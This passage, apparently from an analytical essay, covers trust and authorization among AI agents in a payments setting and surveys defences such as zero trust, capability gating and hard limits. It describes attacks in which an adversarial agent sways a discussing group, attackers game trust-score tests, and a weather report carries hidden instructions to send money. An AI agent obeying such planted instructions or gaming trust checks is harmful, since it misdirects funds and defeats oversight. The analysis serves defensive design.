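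A company can make trusted agents less attractive targets by not giving them valuable privileges. If its payments agent has someone phone the supplier about every new account, a thief gains little by stealing a proven agent's key instead of a newcomer's. Keeping trust scores private also makes it harder for attackers to identify trusted agents, though they may still guess the scores by watching which agents get quick answers. Scores in public registries are visible to everyone.

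The third premise seems the most doubtful, since companies may guard their important agents better. But the protection has to be very good to offset the higher acceptance rate. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over a newcomer and a 2% chance of taking over a proven agent. With the acceptance rates above, an attack through the newcomer succeeds with probability 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.010, and one through the proven agent with probability 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012. The proven agent is still a slightly better target, though it is five times as hard to take over, and a higher payment limit would make it a much better one.

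In the example, proven agents create less exposure than newcomers until q reaches 0.0083, or 1 in 120. Attackers can therefore reverse the benefit of trust even while proven agents are still less dangerous than newcomers.

### Trust passes along chains

The procurement agent may rely on other agents that the payments agent has never heard of:

1. The payments agent trusts the procurement agent.
2. The procurement agent relies on a third agent, which the payments agent hasn't assessed.
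3. It passes on the third agent's claims as if they were its own.
4. Therefore, the payments agent relies on the third agent without knowing it.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit trust in a well-regarded agent without attacking it directly. The attacker takes over an agent with a low reputation and plants instructions in data that the well-regarded agent uses. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) gives a similar example of the confused deputy problem, in which an agent with few permissions forges a message and an agent with more permissions acts on it. Xu and colleagues also warn about chains of trust, but their experiment couldn't test the claim because the seeker spoke to the custodian directly.

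The effect on q can be large. Suppose the procurement agent itself has a 0.005 chance of being compromised but relies on three unassessed agents, each with a 0.05 chance. If it passes on whatever they send, the chance that at least one of the four is compromised is

1 − 0.995 × 0.95³ = 0.147,

which is nearly thirty times the figure for the procurement agent alone. If it catches four in five of the harmful messages from its sources, the chance falls to about 0.035. The payments agent should therefore care as much about how well the procurement agent checks its sources as about its honesty.

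One objection is that trust in an agent may cover only what the agent knows for itself. A payments agent could believe the procurement agent about which goods it ordered but not about a supplier's new bank account. Another objection is that the third agent has been assessed indirectly, because the procurement agent's record would be worse if the third agent had often sent false invoices. This objection holds while the sources stay the same, but the record doesn't show when a source changes or someone takes it over.

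Surapani and colleagues argue that the danger in passing authority along comes from failing to narrow it at each step, not from passing it along in itself. For example, an agent that only has to summarise a file shouldn't inherit permission to change it. *AgentCap* (2026) enforces this narrowing and rechecks every link in the delegation chain for each request.

An agent's credential can still be valid and pass these checks when the agent that delegated to it shows signs of compromise. For such cases, *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes letting a security alert about either agent restrict or reopen the other's work before anyone revokes a credential.

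These methods limit L because a compromised agent has less authority to misuse. They don't stop a false account number from passing down a chain, even when every permission in it is correct, so the number still needs a label showing whether anyone has confirmed it.

When a system pools an agent's record across skills, trust in one skill can also carry over to others. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) points out that verifying the agent's successes doesn't prevent this, because the problem is that they are pooled, not that they might be fake.

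### A stubborn neighbour

When agents discuss a question before deciding, they influence one another repeatedly, which the exposure model leaves out. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026), a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, studies how one persistent agent can change the others' views. It uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people's opinions change in groups.

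Each agent i has a starting opinion sᵢ and a current opinion bᵢ(t). In each round, it updates to

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ)Σⱼwᵢⱼbⱼ(t)].

Here γᵢ is the agent's attachment to its starting opinion, αᵢ is the weight it gives its current opinion, and wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention to others that goes to neighbour j. These shares add up to 1 and are the part of the model that corresponds to trust.

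The simplest case has two agents. An honest agent starts at 0, meaning it is sure that the supplier's new account is fraudulent. Its neighbour insists that the account is genuine and stays at 1. The honest agent has γ = 0.2, so its susceptibility to everything other than its starting opinion is 0.8. It gives weight w to the neighbour and 1 − w to its own current opinion:

b(t+1) = 0.8[(1 − w)b(t) + w].

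The opinion stops changing when b(t+1) = b(t), which gives

b = 0.8w/(1 − 0.8(1 − w)).

With w = 0.2, the honest agent ends at 0.44. With w = 0.8, it ends at 0.76 and thinks the account is probably genuine.

More trust makes the honest agent easier to mislead, but low trust gives it limited protection because the neighbour repeats its claim every round. With w = 0.2, the agent's opinion moves to 0.16 after one round and eventually reaches 0.44. To keep its final opinion below 0.10, the agent would have to give the neighbour a weight of less than about 0.03. If it had no attachment to its starting opinion (γ = 0), any positive weight would eventually move its opinion to 1, and lower trust would only delay this. A payments agent that hears the same claim ten times from the same source should therefore count it once.

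### When one agent takes over a group

Abedini and colleagues extend this to groups of N agents with one attacker who never changes its mind. The strength of peer influence on an honest agent is

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α)/(1 − (1 − γ)α),

which in the two-agent case is the value where the honest agent settles. They say that the attacker takes over when its opinion makes up more than half of the group's average opinion. The condition depends on the attacker's position and, in two cases, on the weight wₐ that honest agents give it.

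| Attacker's position | Condition for takeover | With 6 agents and ψ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star, where the others hear only the centre | ψ > (N − 2)/(2(N − 1)) | Always, since ψ is above 0.4 |
| Group in which everyone hears everyone | wₐ > (N − 2)(1 − ψ)/(Nψ) | wₐ above 0.17 |
| Edge of a star | wₐ > (N − 2)(1 − ψ²)/(2ψ + ψ²(N − 2)) | wₐ above 0.35 |

Multi-agent systems are commonly arranged as a star, with a central orchestrator that hands out work to subagents. The trust weight wₐ given to the orchestrator doesn't matter here because the subagents hear from no other agent. Ranking it below other agents wouldn't protect them, and they would need evidence of their own.

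"Takeover" overstates the attacker's success, because the average includes the attacker's own opinion. In a group of six, one attacker at 1 and five honest agents at 0.40 average 0.50, even though each honest agent still leans towards its original view.

Abedini and colleagues gave six language models 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about choosing a software tool. The agents discussed each question for ten rounds and reported how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. One agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer and rebut the others. The experiments use a stricter measure of attack success: the share of honest agents' answers that changed from right to wrong, counting only questions that all the honest agents got right in the end when there was no attacker.

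With six agents, the attacker succeeded 65% of the time from the centre of a star, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% from the edge of a star, which is the order the theory predicts. The equations explained 85 to 98% of the variation in opinions when the researchers fitted them to all the rounds, and 77 to 97% when they fitted only the earlier rounds and predicted the last three. The second test may be fairly easy, since opinions usually settled within ten rounds and a forecast of no further change might also do well. The agents never calculated anything with the equations, so the fit shows that the model is a useful description of their opinions, not of how they reason.

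### A trust score that helps until attackers earn it

Abedini and colleagues then tested trust as a defence. Before the main task, each agent answered ten questions with known answers. Its trust weight was its accuracy squared, so an agent with eight correct answers got 0.64. The other agents saw this number beside its messages and were instructed to follow agents with high weights instead of the majority.

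The table gives the attacker's success rate. In the third and fourth columns, the attacker knows which questions are the test and answers them correctly.

| Model | No trust scores | Fixed scores, ordinary attacker | Fixed scores, attacker games the test | Scores updated later, attacker games the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
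| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The same scores reduced GPT-OSS's failure rate from 9% to 2% against one attacker but raised it to 95% against another. An attacker that answers every test question correctly has a weight of 1, which is probably higher than the weights of some honest agents, and every agent is then instructed to follow the attacker.

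These figures give a break-even point for fixed scores. Let f be the share of attackers that game the test, and assume that both kinds would do equally well without scores. For GPT-OSS, the scores make matters worse when

0.02(1 − f) + 0.95f > 0.09,

which is true if f is above about 8%. The break-even is 12% for MiniMax, 21% for GPT-5 mini, 33% for Qwen3 and 49% for Ministral. A company that expects many attackers to prepare would be better off with no scores than with fixed ones.

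Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions helped a lot. Abedini and colleagues conclude that their defence holds against attackers that adapt, but for three of the five models the attacker still did better than it would have without trust scores. They point out that this is a worst case, because an attacker wouldn't normally know which questions were the test. But they acknowledge that an attacker may care about only a few decisions that the test doesn't cover, as a patient fraudster would.

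### The costs of distrust

Trusting newcomers less can cost more than it saves. Suppose the payments agent blocks 90% of newcomers' harmful requests but also 60% of their sound ones. If 95% of their requests are sound and paying a small bill promptly is worth 5 dollars, blocking sound requests costs the company an average of 0.95 × 0.6 × 5 = 2.85 dollars per request. On bills of 50 dollars, blocking harmful requests prevents average losses of only 0.05 × 0.9 × 50 = 2.25 dollars, so the company would do better to pay every small bill. For payments of 50,000 dollars with a benefit of 100, the same level of suspicion is well worth it, because it costs an average of 57 dollars per request and prevents losses of 2,250.

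Distrust also takes up reviewers' time. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive in a day, 800 from proven agents and 200 from newcomers, and a single reviewer has eight hours. At the earlier rates, 4 of the requests from proven agents and 10 of those from newcomers are harmful.

- If she reviews everything, she has about half a minute for each request. Suppose she catches 30% of the harmful ones at that speed. About 10 get through.
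- If she reviews only the newcomers' requests, she has 2.4 minutes for each. Suppose she now catches 90%. One of the newcomers' harmful requests gets through, plus the 4 from proven agents, making 5.

In this example, which uses invented catch rates, trusting the proven agents halves the number of harmful payments. The reviewer's attention is limited, and reviewing every request would leave her only half a minute for each. That would be better only if she could catch more than 64% of harmful requests in that time. She should still check any very large payment from a proven agent.

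Distrust can keep agents from agreeing when they discuss a question. Abedini and colleagues note that making honest agents more stubborn protects them from an attacker but makes consensus harder to reach. Greater stubbornness also gives more influence to any honest agent that is wrong.

People may also find ways around a system that refuses too much. A manager whose supplier is threatening to stop deliveries might borrow a colleague's login or have someone turn off the check. If requests sent this way face no checks, a few are enough to undo the benefit. With a = 0.1 in the official system, exposure doubles once about one request in nine bypasses it. This calculation doesn't show that staff behave this way, but a company can look for signs of it by comparing the payments its agent approved with those that left the bank.

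### A paradox or a trade-off

Relaxing checks and widening permissions are ordinary trade-offs, not paradoxes. The company gets faster payments in exchange for larger expected losses, and it can choose the balance between them. The rise in disclosure that Xu and colleagues measured is at most a trade-off of this kind.

When trust passes along a chain of agents, the receiving agent misjudges q. The payments agent has good evidence about the procurement agent but applies it to a message that three other agents helped write. Better information about those three agents would correct the mistake, and the company would give up only the resources needed to collect it.

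"Paradox" is a reasonable word when acting on the evidence for trust makes the evidence false. Suppose that attackers respond to how readily the payments agent grants proven agents' requests, so that

q = 0.005 + 0.025a.

While a is close to 0, only about 1 in 200 proven agents is hostile. The company measures this correctly, concludes that proven agents are ten times safer than newcomers, and raises a to 0.6. Attackers then move to proven agents, q rises to 0.02, and exposure is $12 per request instead of the $3 the company expected.

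Even then, the company doesn't have to give up trust. With L at 1,000 dollars, exposure from proven agents is 5a + 25a², which stays below the newcomers' 5 dollars until a reaches about 0.36. The payments agent could still be more than three times as ready to grant a proven agent's request as a newcomer's. But nobody has measured how strongly attackers respond to trust between agents. Abedini and colleagues show what an attacker can gain by earning trust, but their attacker couldn't choose its target. So a company would have to raise a in small steps and measure q again after each one, and a patient attacker could wait until the steps were finished before attacking.

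## Rules for how far status may change a decision

A company that considers a requester's status has to decide what a good record may change. It might approve the procurement agent's request for 50 dollars of supplies without a phone call, but give the agent's record no weight when 50,000 dollars would go to a new account. The rules designers have proposed differ most when the record is excellent and a mistake would be expensive.

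### What zero trust permits

People often cite zero trust as a reason to ignore status altogether. The standard reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) by Scott Rose and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published as NIST SP 800-207. It responded to the old practice of letting any machine inside a company's firewall reach most of the others. *Agent-ZTA* summarises zero trust as granting no trust based on network location alone and explicitly evaluating each access. A policy engine makes the decision, and a separate enforcement point carries it out.

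The policy engine decides using what NIST calls a trust algorithm. Its inputs include the request, the requester's attributes and past behaviour, the state of its device, the resource's requirements and reports of current threats. NIST describes two ways to combine them. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if every condition on a list is met. A score-based algorithm computes a confidence level from the weighted inputs and compares that level with a threshold for the resource. A requester that scores below the threshold may get reduced access, such as permission to read a file but not change it.

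Designers also choose whether the algorithm judges each request alone or considers the requester's recent history. NIST prefers using history where the company's systems allow it, because a thief with stolen credentials may stay within the owner's role but behave unusually.

A payments agent can therefore use a trust score and still follow zero trust. It would violate zero trust if it skipped a fresh evaluation and paid request (b) just because the procurement agent passed an evaluation last month. Zero trust leaves open whether a high enough score should be able to outweigh a high risk.

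### Five rules and two payments

The table gives the verdict under each of five rules. The last column shows what happens if the procurement agent first sends 500 sound requests with no failures.

| Rule | (a) 50 dollars | (b) 50,000 dollars to a new account | (b) after 500 sound requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status never counts | Pay | Phone the supplier | Phone the supplier |
| Good status offsets risk in one score | Pay | Depends on the weights | More likely to pay |
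| Status must clear a threshold set by the request | Pay | Phone the supplier | Pay |
| Status can only tighten scrutiny | Pay | Phone the supplier | Phone the supplier |
| Status counts inside hard limits | Pay | Phone the supplier | Phone the supplier |

These verdicts assume that the agent is allowed to have small bills paid and that the company normally phones before paying a new account. The threshold comes from the expected-loss rule. Three of the rules agree on every payment in the table but differ in how they treat newcomers and agents with bad records.

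### Ignoring status

If status never counts, the payments agent looks up what the requester is allowed to ask for and ignores its past behavior. This works best when a check takes little effort compared with the loss it could prevent, as the phone call does for (b). It also gives fraudsters no reason to build, buy or steal a reputation.

The rule does worse on small routine payments. Suppose 90% of requests for 50 dollars come from proven agents, whose requests are sound 99% of the time, and 10% come from newcomers, whose requests are sound half the time. With the earlier costs and benefits, paying everyone gains the company about 1.75 dollars per request on average, while paying only the proven agents gains about 4 dollars.

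Ignoring status also means ignoring a bad record. An agent whose last ten requests were fraudulent would keep getting its small bills paid until someone withdrew its permission. That person would be acting on the agent's record, so status would still affect whether its bills were paid.

### Letting trust pay for risk

A single score that adds trust and subtracts risk can rank a trusted agent's riskiest request above a newcomer's harmless one. In the formula from *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, trust has a weight of 0.5 and risk a weight of −0.2. Suppose a newcomer and the procurement agent are equally stable. The newcomer, with a trust score of 0.5, gets 0.25 from trust and risk for a request with no risk, such as reading a public price list. The procurement agent, with a trust score of 0.99, gets 0.295 for a request at the maximum risk, such as redirecting 50,000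 dollars. Any cut-off that allows the newcomer's request would therefore also allow the procurement agent's.

Different weights would fix this example, but the designer would have to find weights that never produce a similar one. The rule is better suited to sorting requests than to approving them. A reviewer with time for 50 of the day's 1,000 small bills could reasonably start with those that have the worst combined scores, since a mistake in the order does little harm.

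### Thresholds that rise with the risk

Budzyn and colleagues propose that an orchestrator assess each task's risk and set a minimum trust score to match, so that agents with modest scores can take routine tasks but only those with high scores can take critical ones. If an agent's score falls below a global minimum, a program on a blockchain revokes its credentials, which removes it from the network.

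This scheme is for choosing which agent gets a task, but a payments agent could use the same idea to decide whose requests to obey. Its weakness is that the score combines latency, computing cost and economic efficiency with verified proofs and monitoring data, so an agent might qualify for critical work partly by being fast and cheap to run. A payments agent should leave speed and cost out of its score.

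A threshold that depends on the request is easier to audit than a combined score, because the company can state in advance what each kind of payment requires. But a good record still allows an agent to make riskier requests, so a patient fraudster can reach the expected-loss threshold for (b) with 500 honest requests. The designer can prevent this only by setting a threshold that no record can reach, which makes it a hard limit.

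### Trust-Gated Capability Control

The most elaborate threshold rule is Trust-Gated Capability Control, from Nipu and colleagues. A capability here is permission to do something, such as call a tool or write to a file. For each agent, the system keeps five trust scores, called layers: epistemic (whether its claims are reliable), behavioural (whether it cooperates), role (whether it keeps to its job), social (whether it is accountable to others) and institutional (whether it follows the governing rules). Each layer has its own discounted count of successes and failures.

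At every interaction, the system takes four steps.

1. It lowers each layer's score for weaknesses in the layers beneath it. If Cₗₖ is how much layer l depends on layer k, from 0 to 1, it multiplies Tₗ by 1 − Cₗₖ(1 − Tₖ) for every lower layer k.
2. It combines the adjusted scores T̃ₗ into Φ = (Σαₗ T̃ₗᵖ)^(1/p). The weights αₗ add up to 1, and the order p is negative. The further p is below zero, the closer Φ comes to the lowest score.
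3. It grants a capability only if Φ reaches that capability's threshold and each layer the capability requires reaches its own minimum.
4. It issues the permission as a short-lived token and revokes it as soon as a later calculation falls short.

If an agent's epistemic score falls to 0.3, its behavioural score is a perfect 1 and the dependence between them is 0.5, the adjusted behavioural score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. An agent therefore can't fully make up for unreliable claims by being agreeable.

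The theorem that Nipu and colleagues present as breaking the trust-vulnerability paradox puts a ceiling on Φ. If a layer on which all the others depend has fallen to δ or below, then

Φ ≤ κδ, where κ = (smallest weight)^(1/p).

The agent therefore loses every capability with a threshold above κδ, however high its behavioural score. The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on p. The table assumes five equal weights and a failed layer at 0.3. The last column shows the highest average the agent could have, with the other four layers at 1 and no dependence between layers.

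| Order p | κ | Guaranteed ceiling | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| −2 | 2.24 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| −5 | 1.38 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

At order −5, the agent loses capabilities with thresholds above about 0.41. At order −1, the theorem guarantees nothing, because its bound is no lower than the maximum score of 1. The agent would still lose capabilities with thresholds above 0.68, based on its actual average, so the system is somewhat safer at that order than the theorem guarantees.

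Φ also depends on the weights, which the system is meant to shift towards layers whose failures have recently caused harm. This leaves less weight for layers that have never failed. If a layer's weight had dropped to 0.02, Φ could still be as high as 0.64 after that layer collapsed to 0.3, even at order −5. The method would then be least sensitive to a kind of failure it had not seen before.

### What the theorem leaves out

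The theorem applies only after a check has lowered the failed layer's score. With the forged letter, that check would have to show before the payment that the account number is wrong. A phone call to the supplier could do that, but the payments agent could then refuse (b) without a trust score.

Without the call, the agent would settle at a score of 0.97 on each layer if it passes 99% of the checks and failures weigh three times as much as successes. Even if the four higher layers depend fully on the epistemic one, Φ is about 0.95 at order −6, the order Nipu and colleagues used in their simulation. That is above a threshold of 0.9, so the 50,000 dollars would be released.

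The same arithmetic gives ordinary agents a low Φ. An agent that passes 90% of the checks on every layer scores 0.75 on each of the five layers and, with full dependence, has a Φ of 0.58. That is just above the simulation's cut-off of 0.55, so raising the cut-off to 0.60 would normally exclude this agent.

Nipu and colleagues ran a one-agent simulation and also checked their bounds on the average in 20,000 random cases, finding no violations. A correctly proved inequality can't fail such a test, so the result confirms the algebra and the code but not the method's performance with real agents. They compared their rule only with one based on behaviour alone, and did not measure how many tasks were completed or how many honest agents were wrongly denied. The method is a sensible way to stop good conduct from hiding a known weakness, but it has not resolved the tension between useful trust and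 exposure.

### Letting status count only against a requester

*Agent Control Protocol*, a specification for approving agents' actions, adds up a risk score as follows:

risk = min(100, action + resource + context + history + anomalies).

A payment starts with 35 points. Using a sensitive resource adds 15, and using a restricted one adds 45. A recent denial adds 20, and an unusual frequency of requests adds 15. None of the published values for history is negative, so 98 sound requests leave the total unchanged.

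Each agent also has an autonomy level from 0 to 4, which determines its thresholds. At level 2, the standard level, the system approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score from 40 to 69 to a person and refuses those that score 70 or more. At level 0 it refuses all requests.

| Payment request from a level-2 agent | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Public resource, clean history | 35 | Approve |
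| Public resource, recent denial | 55 | Human review |
| Sensitive resource, clean history | 50 | Human review |
| Restricted resource, clean history | 80 | Refuse |

The amount and the payee don't affect this score, so (a) and (b) would get the same score if they used the same class of resource. The protocol distinguishes them by requiring a payment token to state a maximum amount and a currency, and by requiring the receiver to validate the payee. The requester's identity, permission and delegation chain must also pass their checks, so a forbidden payment fails even if its risk score is low. Good status could still affect the decision if a company promoted agents with clean records to an autonomy level with looser thresholds.

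Counting a requester's past requests against it is very effective at stopping repeated requests from a single agent. In one test, an agent sent 500 requests for financial transfers, each worth 35 points. The system approved all 500 when it had no memory of earlier requests. With memory, it approved the first two, sent the third for review and began refusing at around the eleventh. But in a test with several agents, each got its own two approvals, so 25 agents could get 50 transfers approved.

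The main failure of a rule that lets status only tighten checks is that an agent with a bad record gains by returning under a new name, because no agent can have a better status than a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick's analysis of cheap pseudonyms predicts this. The company has to prevent it by controlling who receives permission to request payments.

An attacker can also use the rule to get an honest agent locked out. In a demonstration with DeepSeek-R1 8B, a weather report contained hidden instructions to send money to an attacker. The agent tried twice to send the money, and the system refused both times. The system then also refused the user's own request to move 50 dollars to savings, because the demonstration put every transfer in the restricted class. This third denial locked the agent out for 300 seconds. A company that runs payroll through such an agent would want a person to be able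 to lift the lock quickly.

### Bad news along a delegation chain

A requester's status can worsen because of another agent. Suppose the purchasing manager's own agent passed her approval power to the procurement agent, and the security team later discovers that someone has taken over the manager's agent. The procurement agent has done nothing wrong, and its credential is still valid.

Under *Agent Control Protocol*, revoking the token held by the manager's agent also voids every token that descends from it. This stops the procurement agent from paying a thief's invoices, but it also stops any harmless work that depends on the same token. The revocation takes effect only when a receiver learns of it.

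*Agent-ZTA* makes finer cuts. It distinguishes D, everything an agent received permission to do through a particular chain, from E(t), what the agent may do at time t. The rule is

E(t) ⊆ D.

Security reports can shrink E(t), and recovery can restore it, but only up to D. The company's policy determines which upstream agents' conditions affect which actions. After the noon alert, the procurement agent might still be able to look up invoices but not have them paid. The system also refuses payment if the record of the manager's agent's condition is missing or out of date.

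Reports can also affect agents further up the chain. An alert that the procurement agent has read a malicious email can restrict the manager's agent only on tasks that depend on the procurement agent. This is more proportionate than treating every connected agent as compromised.

No experiments have tested the design, and it relies on another system to detect the compromise. Because it refuses requests when information is missing, an attacker who blocks the security reports could stop all payments. A company might accept that risk for payments to new accounts but not for wages.

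### Hard limits with room inside

A hard limit is a rule that applies no matter how much the requester is trusted. Surapani and colleagues advise that risk scores must not replace fixed checks for non-negotiable constraints. In their example, a policy may forbid sending personal data outside the company without explicit approval, while a score determines whether an already permitted action needs another approval or extra logging.

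For the payments agent, the limits might be these:

- It never changes a supplier's bank details at another agent's request.
- It makes no payment to a new account until someone has confirmed the account through a contact already on file.
- Without a person's approval, it pays at most 100 dollars at a time and 500 dollars a day across all requesters.

Status can then determine whether the company pays a small bill at once or holds it for review. The company can start every entitled agent with the full allowance and reduce it after bad news, or start newcomers lower and let them earn more. Both approaches treat an agent with a long clean record the same way. If newcomers start lower, honest ones lose some business, but an agent with a bad record no longer gains by returning under a new name.

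The limits cap losses even when the trust estimate is wrong. If every requester were fraudulent and the company took 14 days to notice, it would lose at most 500 × 14 = 7,000 dollars through payments that nobody approved. The daily limit has to cover all requesters together, because if each of ten agents had its own limit of 500 dollars, the possible loss would be 70,000 dollars.

A serious objection to categorical rules is that refusing a request that is almost certain to be sound is a mistake, and that some level of certainty should be enough for any payment. This is right in principle. But no realistic record justifies skipping the 5-dollar call about (b), so in that case the limit only requires the company to make the call and perhaps accept a short delay.

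Hard limits fail when the company puts them in the wrong place. Surapani and colleagues list payments among the high-risk actions that the owner must approve again. Taken literally, this rule would require a person to approve every 50-dollar bill, and Surapani and colleagues also warn that too many confirmations lead people to approve mechanically. A limit based on the amount and the account would leave the reviewer free to examine (b) properly.

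The people who can lift a limit also become targets. A fraudster who can't get past the payments agent may phone the finance office instead. The limit also stops working if the company makes exceptions for its most trusted agents, because each exception turns it back into a threshold that enough trust can overcome.

### In the model, in a gate or in both

A developer could put any of these rules in the language model's instructions, or in ordinary software between the model and the bank. Surapani and colleagues argue that the authoritative check must be outside the model. Training and instructions make a model less likely to propose forbidden actions but can't guarantee that it never will. A model may also have learned to score well in training without pursuing what its designers intended, so its own judgement should not be the final check on what it may do.

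A gate close to the model can check a request against the task and the messages that led to it, but an attacker may find a way around the gate. One close to the bank is harder to avoid but may receive only a valid credential, an amount and an account number. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers, with the model as a first filter.

A gate can refuse payments to accounts that aren't on the approved list more reliably than a model can, but it won't catch a misspelling of the supplier's name in the supplier's letter, which a model might. The safest combination lets the model stop payments that the gate would allow, but never lets it override the gate's refusals.

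Suppose, using invented figures, that the gate lets through 5% of harmful requests and the model misses 40% of those. Together they let through 2% of harmful requests. If the gate wrongly stops 1% of sound requests and the model wrongly stops 3% of the rest, together they hold up about 4% of sound requests. The benefit shrinks when the same forgery gets past both. For instance, if the fraudster has already got his account onto the approved list, a model that checks the same list will find nothing wrong.

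If the gate already uses the requester's record, the model probably shouldn't see the score, because a high score would otherwise relax both checks. Removing names and scores before the model reads the request would keep its judgement more independent, though the tests of hiding identity labels showed only mixed benefits.

When the gate refers a payment to a human reviewer, the content of the approval message also matters. Surapani and colleagues suggest showing the operation, its details, the sources that influenced it and the available alternatives. For (b), the reviewer needs to see that the account is new and that its number came from an email. A message that only asked "Approve payment from trusted agent?" would leave out both facts.

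### Believing an agent without obeying it

A more modest proposal would let status affect which claims the payments agent believes, which agents it consults and how much it checks, but not what any agent is authorized to do. Based on the procurement agent's record, the payments agent could accept its report that the paper has arrived, ask it about a missing invoice before asking a newcomer, and audit its small bills less often.

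This is attractive for routing, because choosing whom to ask commits the company to little. The thresholds of Budzyn and colleagues serve this purpose. It also works for random audits of small bills. If the company audits 10% of a proven agent's bills at random, an agent that sends 20 false ones has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. A single false request for 50,000 dollars would have only a 10% chance of being caught, so large payments shouldn't depend on random audits.

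The objection is that agents act on what they believe. Suppose the payments agent may pay the supplier at its current account. If it believes the procurement agent about which account is current, the money goes to the fraudster. The permission depended on which account was current, and the payments agent relied on the procurement agent's reputation to decide that. The reputation has therefore in effect authorized the transfer, even though nobody has widened any permission.

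A company can meet much of this objection by separating the facts that determine whether a payment is permitted from the rest. A fact belongs in the first group if changing it alone would turn a forbidden payment into a permitted one. The supplier's account number is such a fact, so the payments agent should accept it only on fixed evidence, such as a confirmation through a contact on file. The agent can take the procurement agent's word for other details, such as the paper arriving in two boxes.

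However, the separation is never complete. Request (a) also depends on whether the company owes 50 dollars for supplies. If the payments agent believes it does because the procurement agent has been right before, it is authorizing the payment partly on the basis of status. The company could require a matching order and delivery note for every small bill, and software may make that cheap. Otherwise, it is allowing small payments to be authorized partly on reputation, and it should set the daily limit with that in mind.
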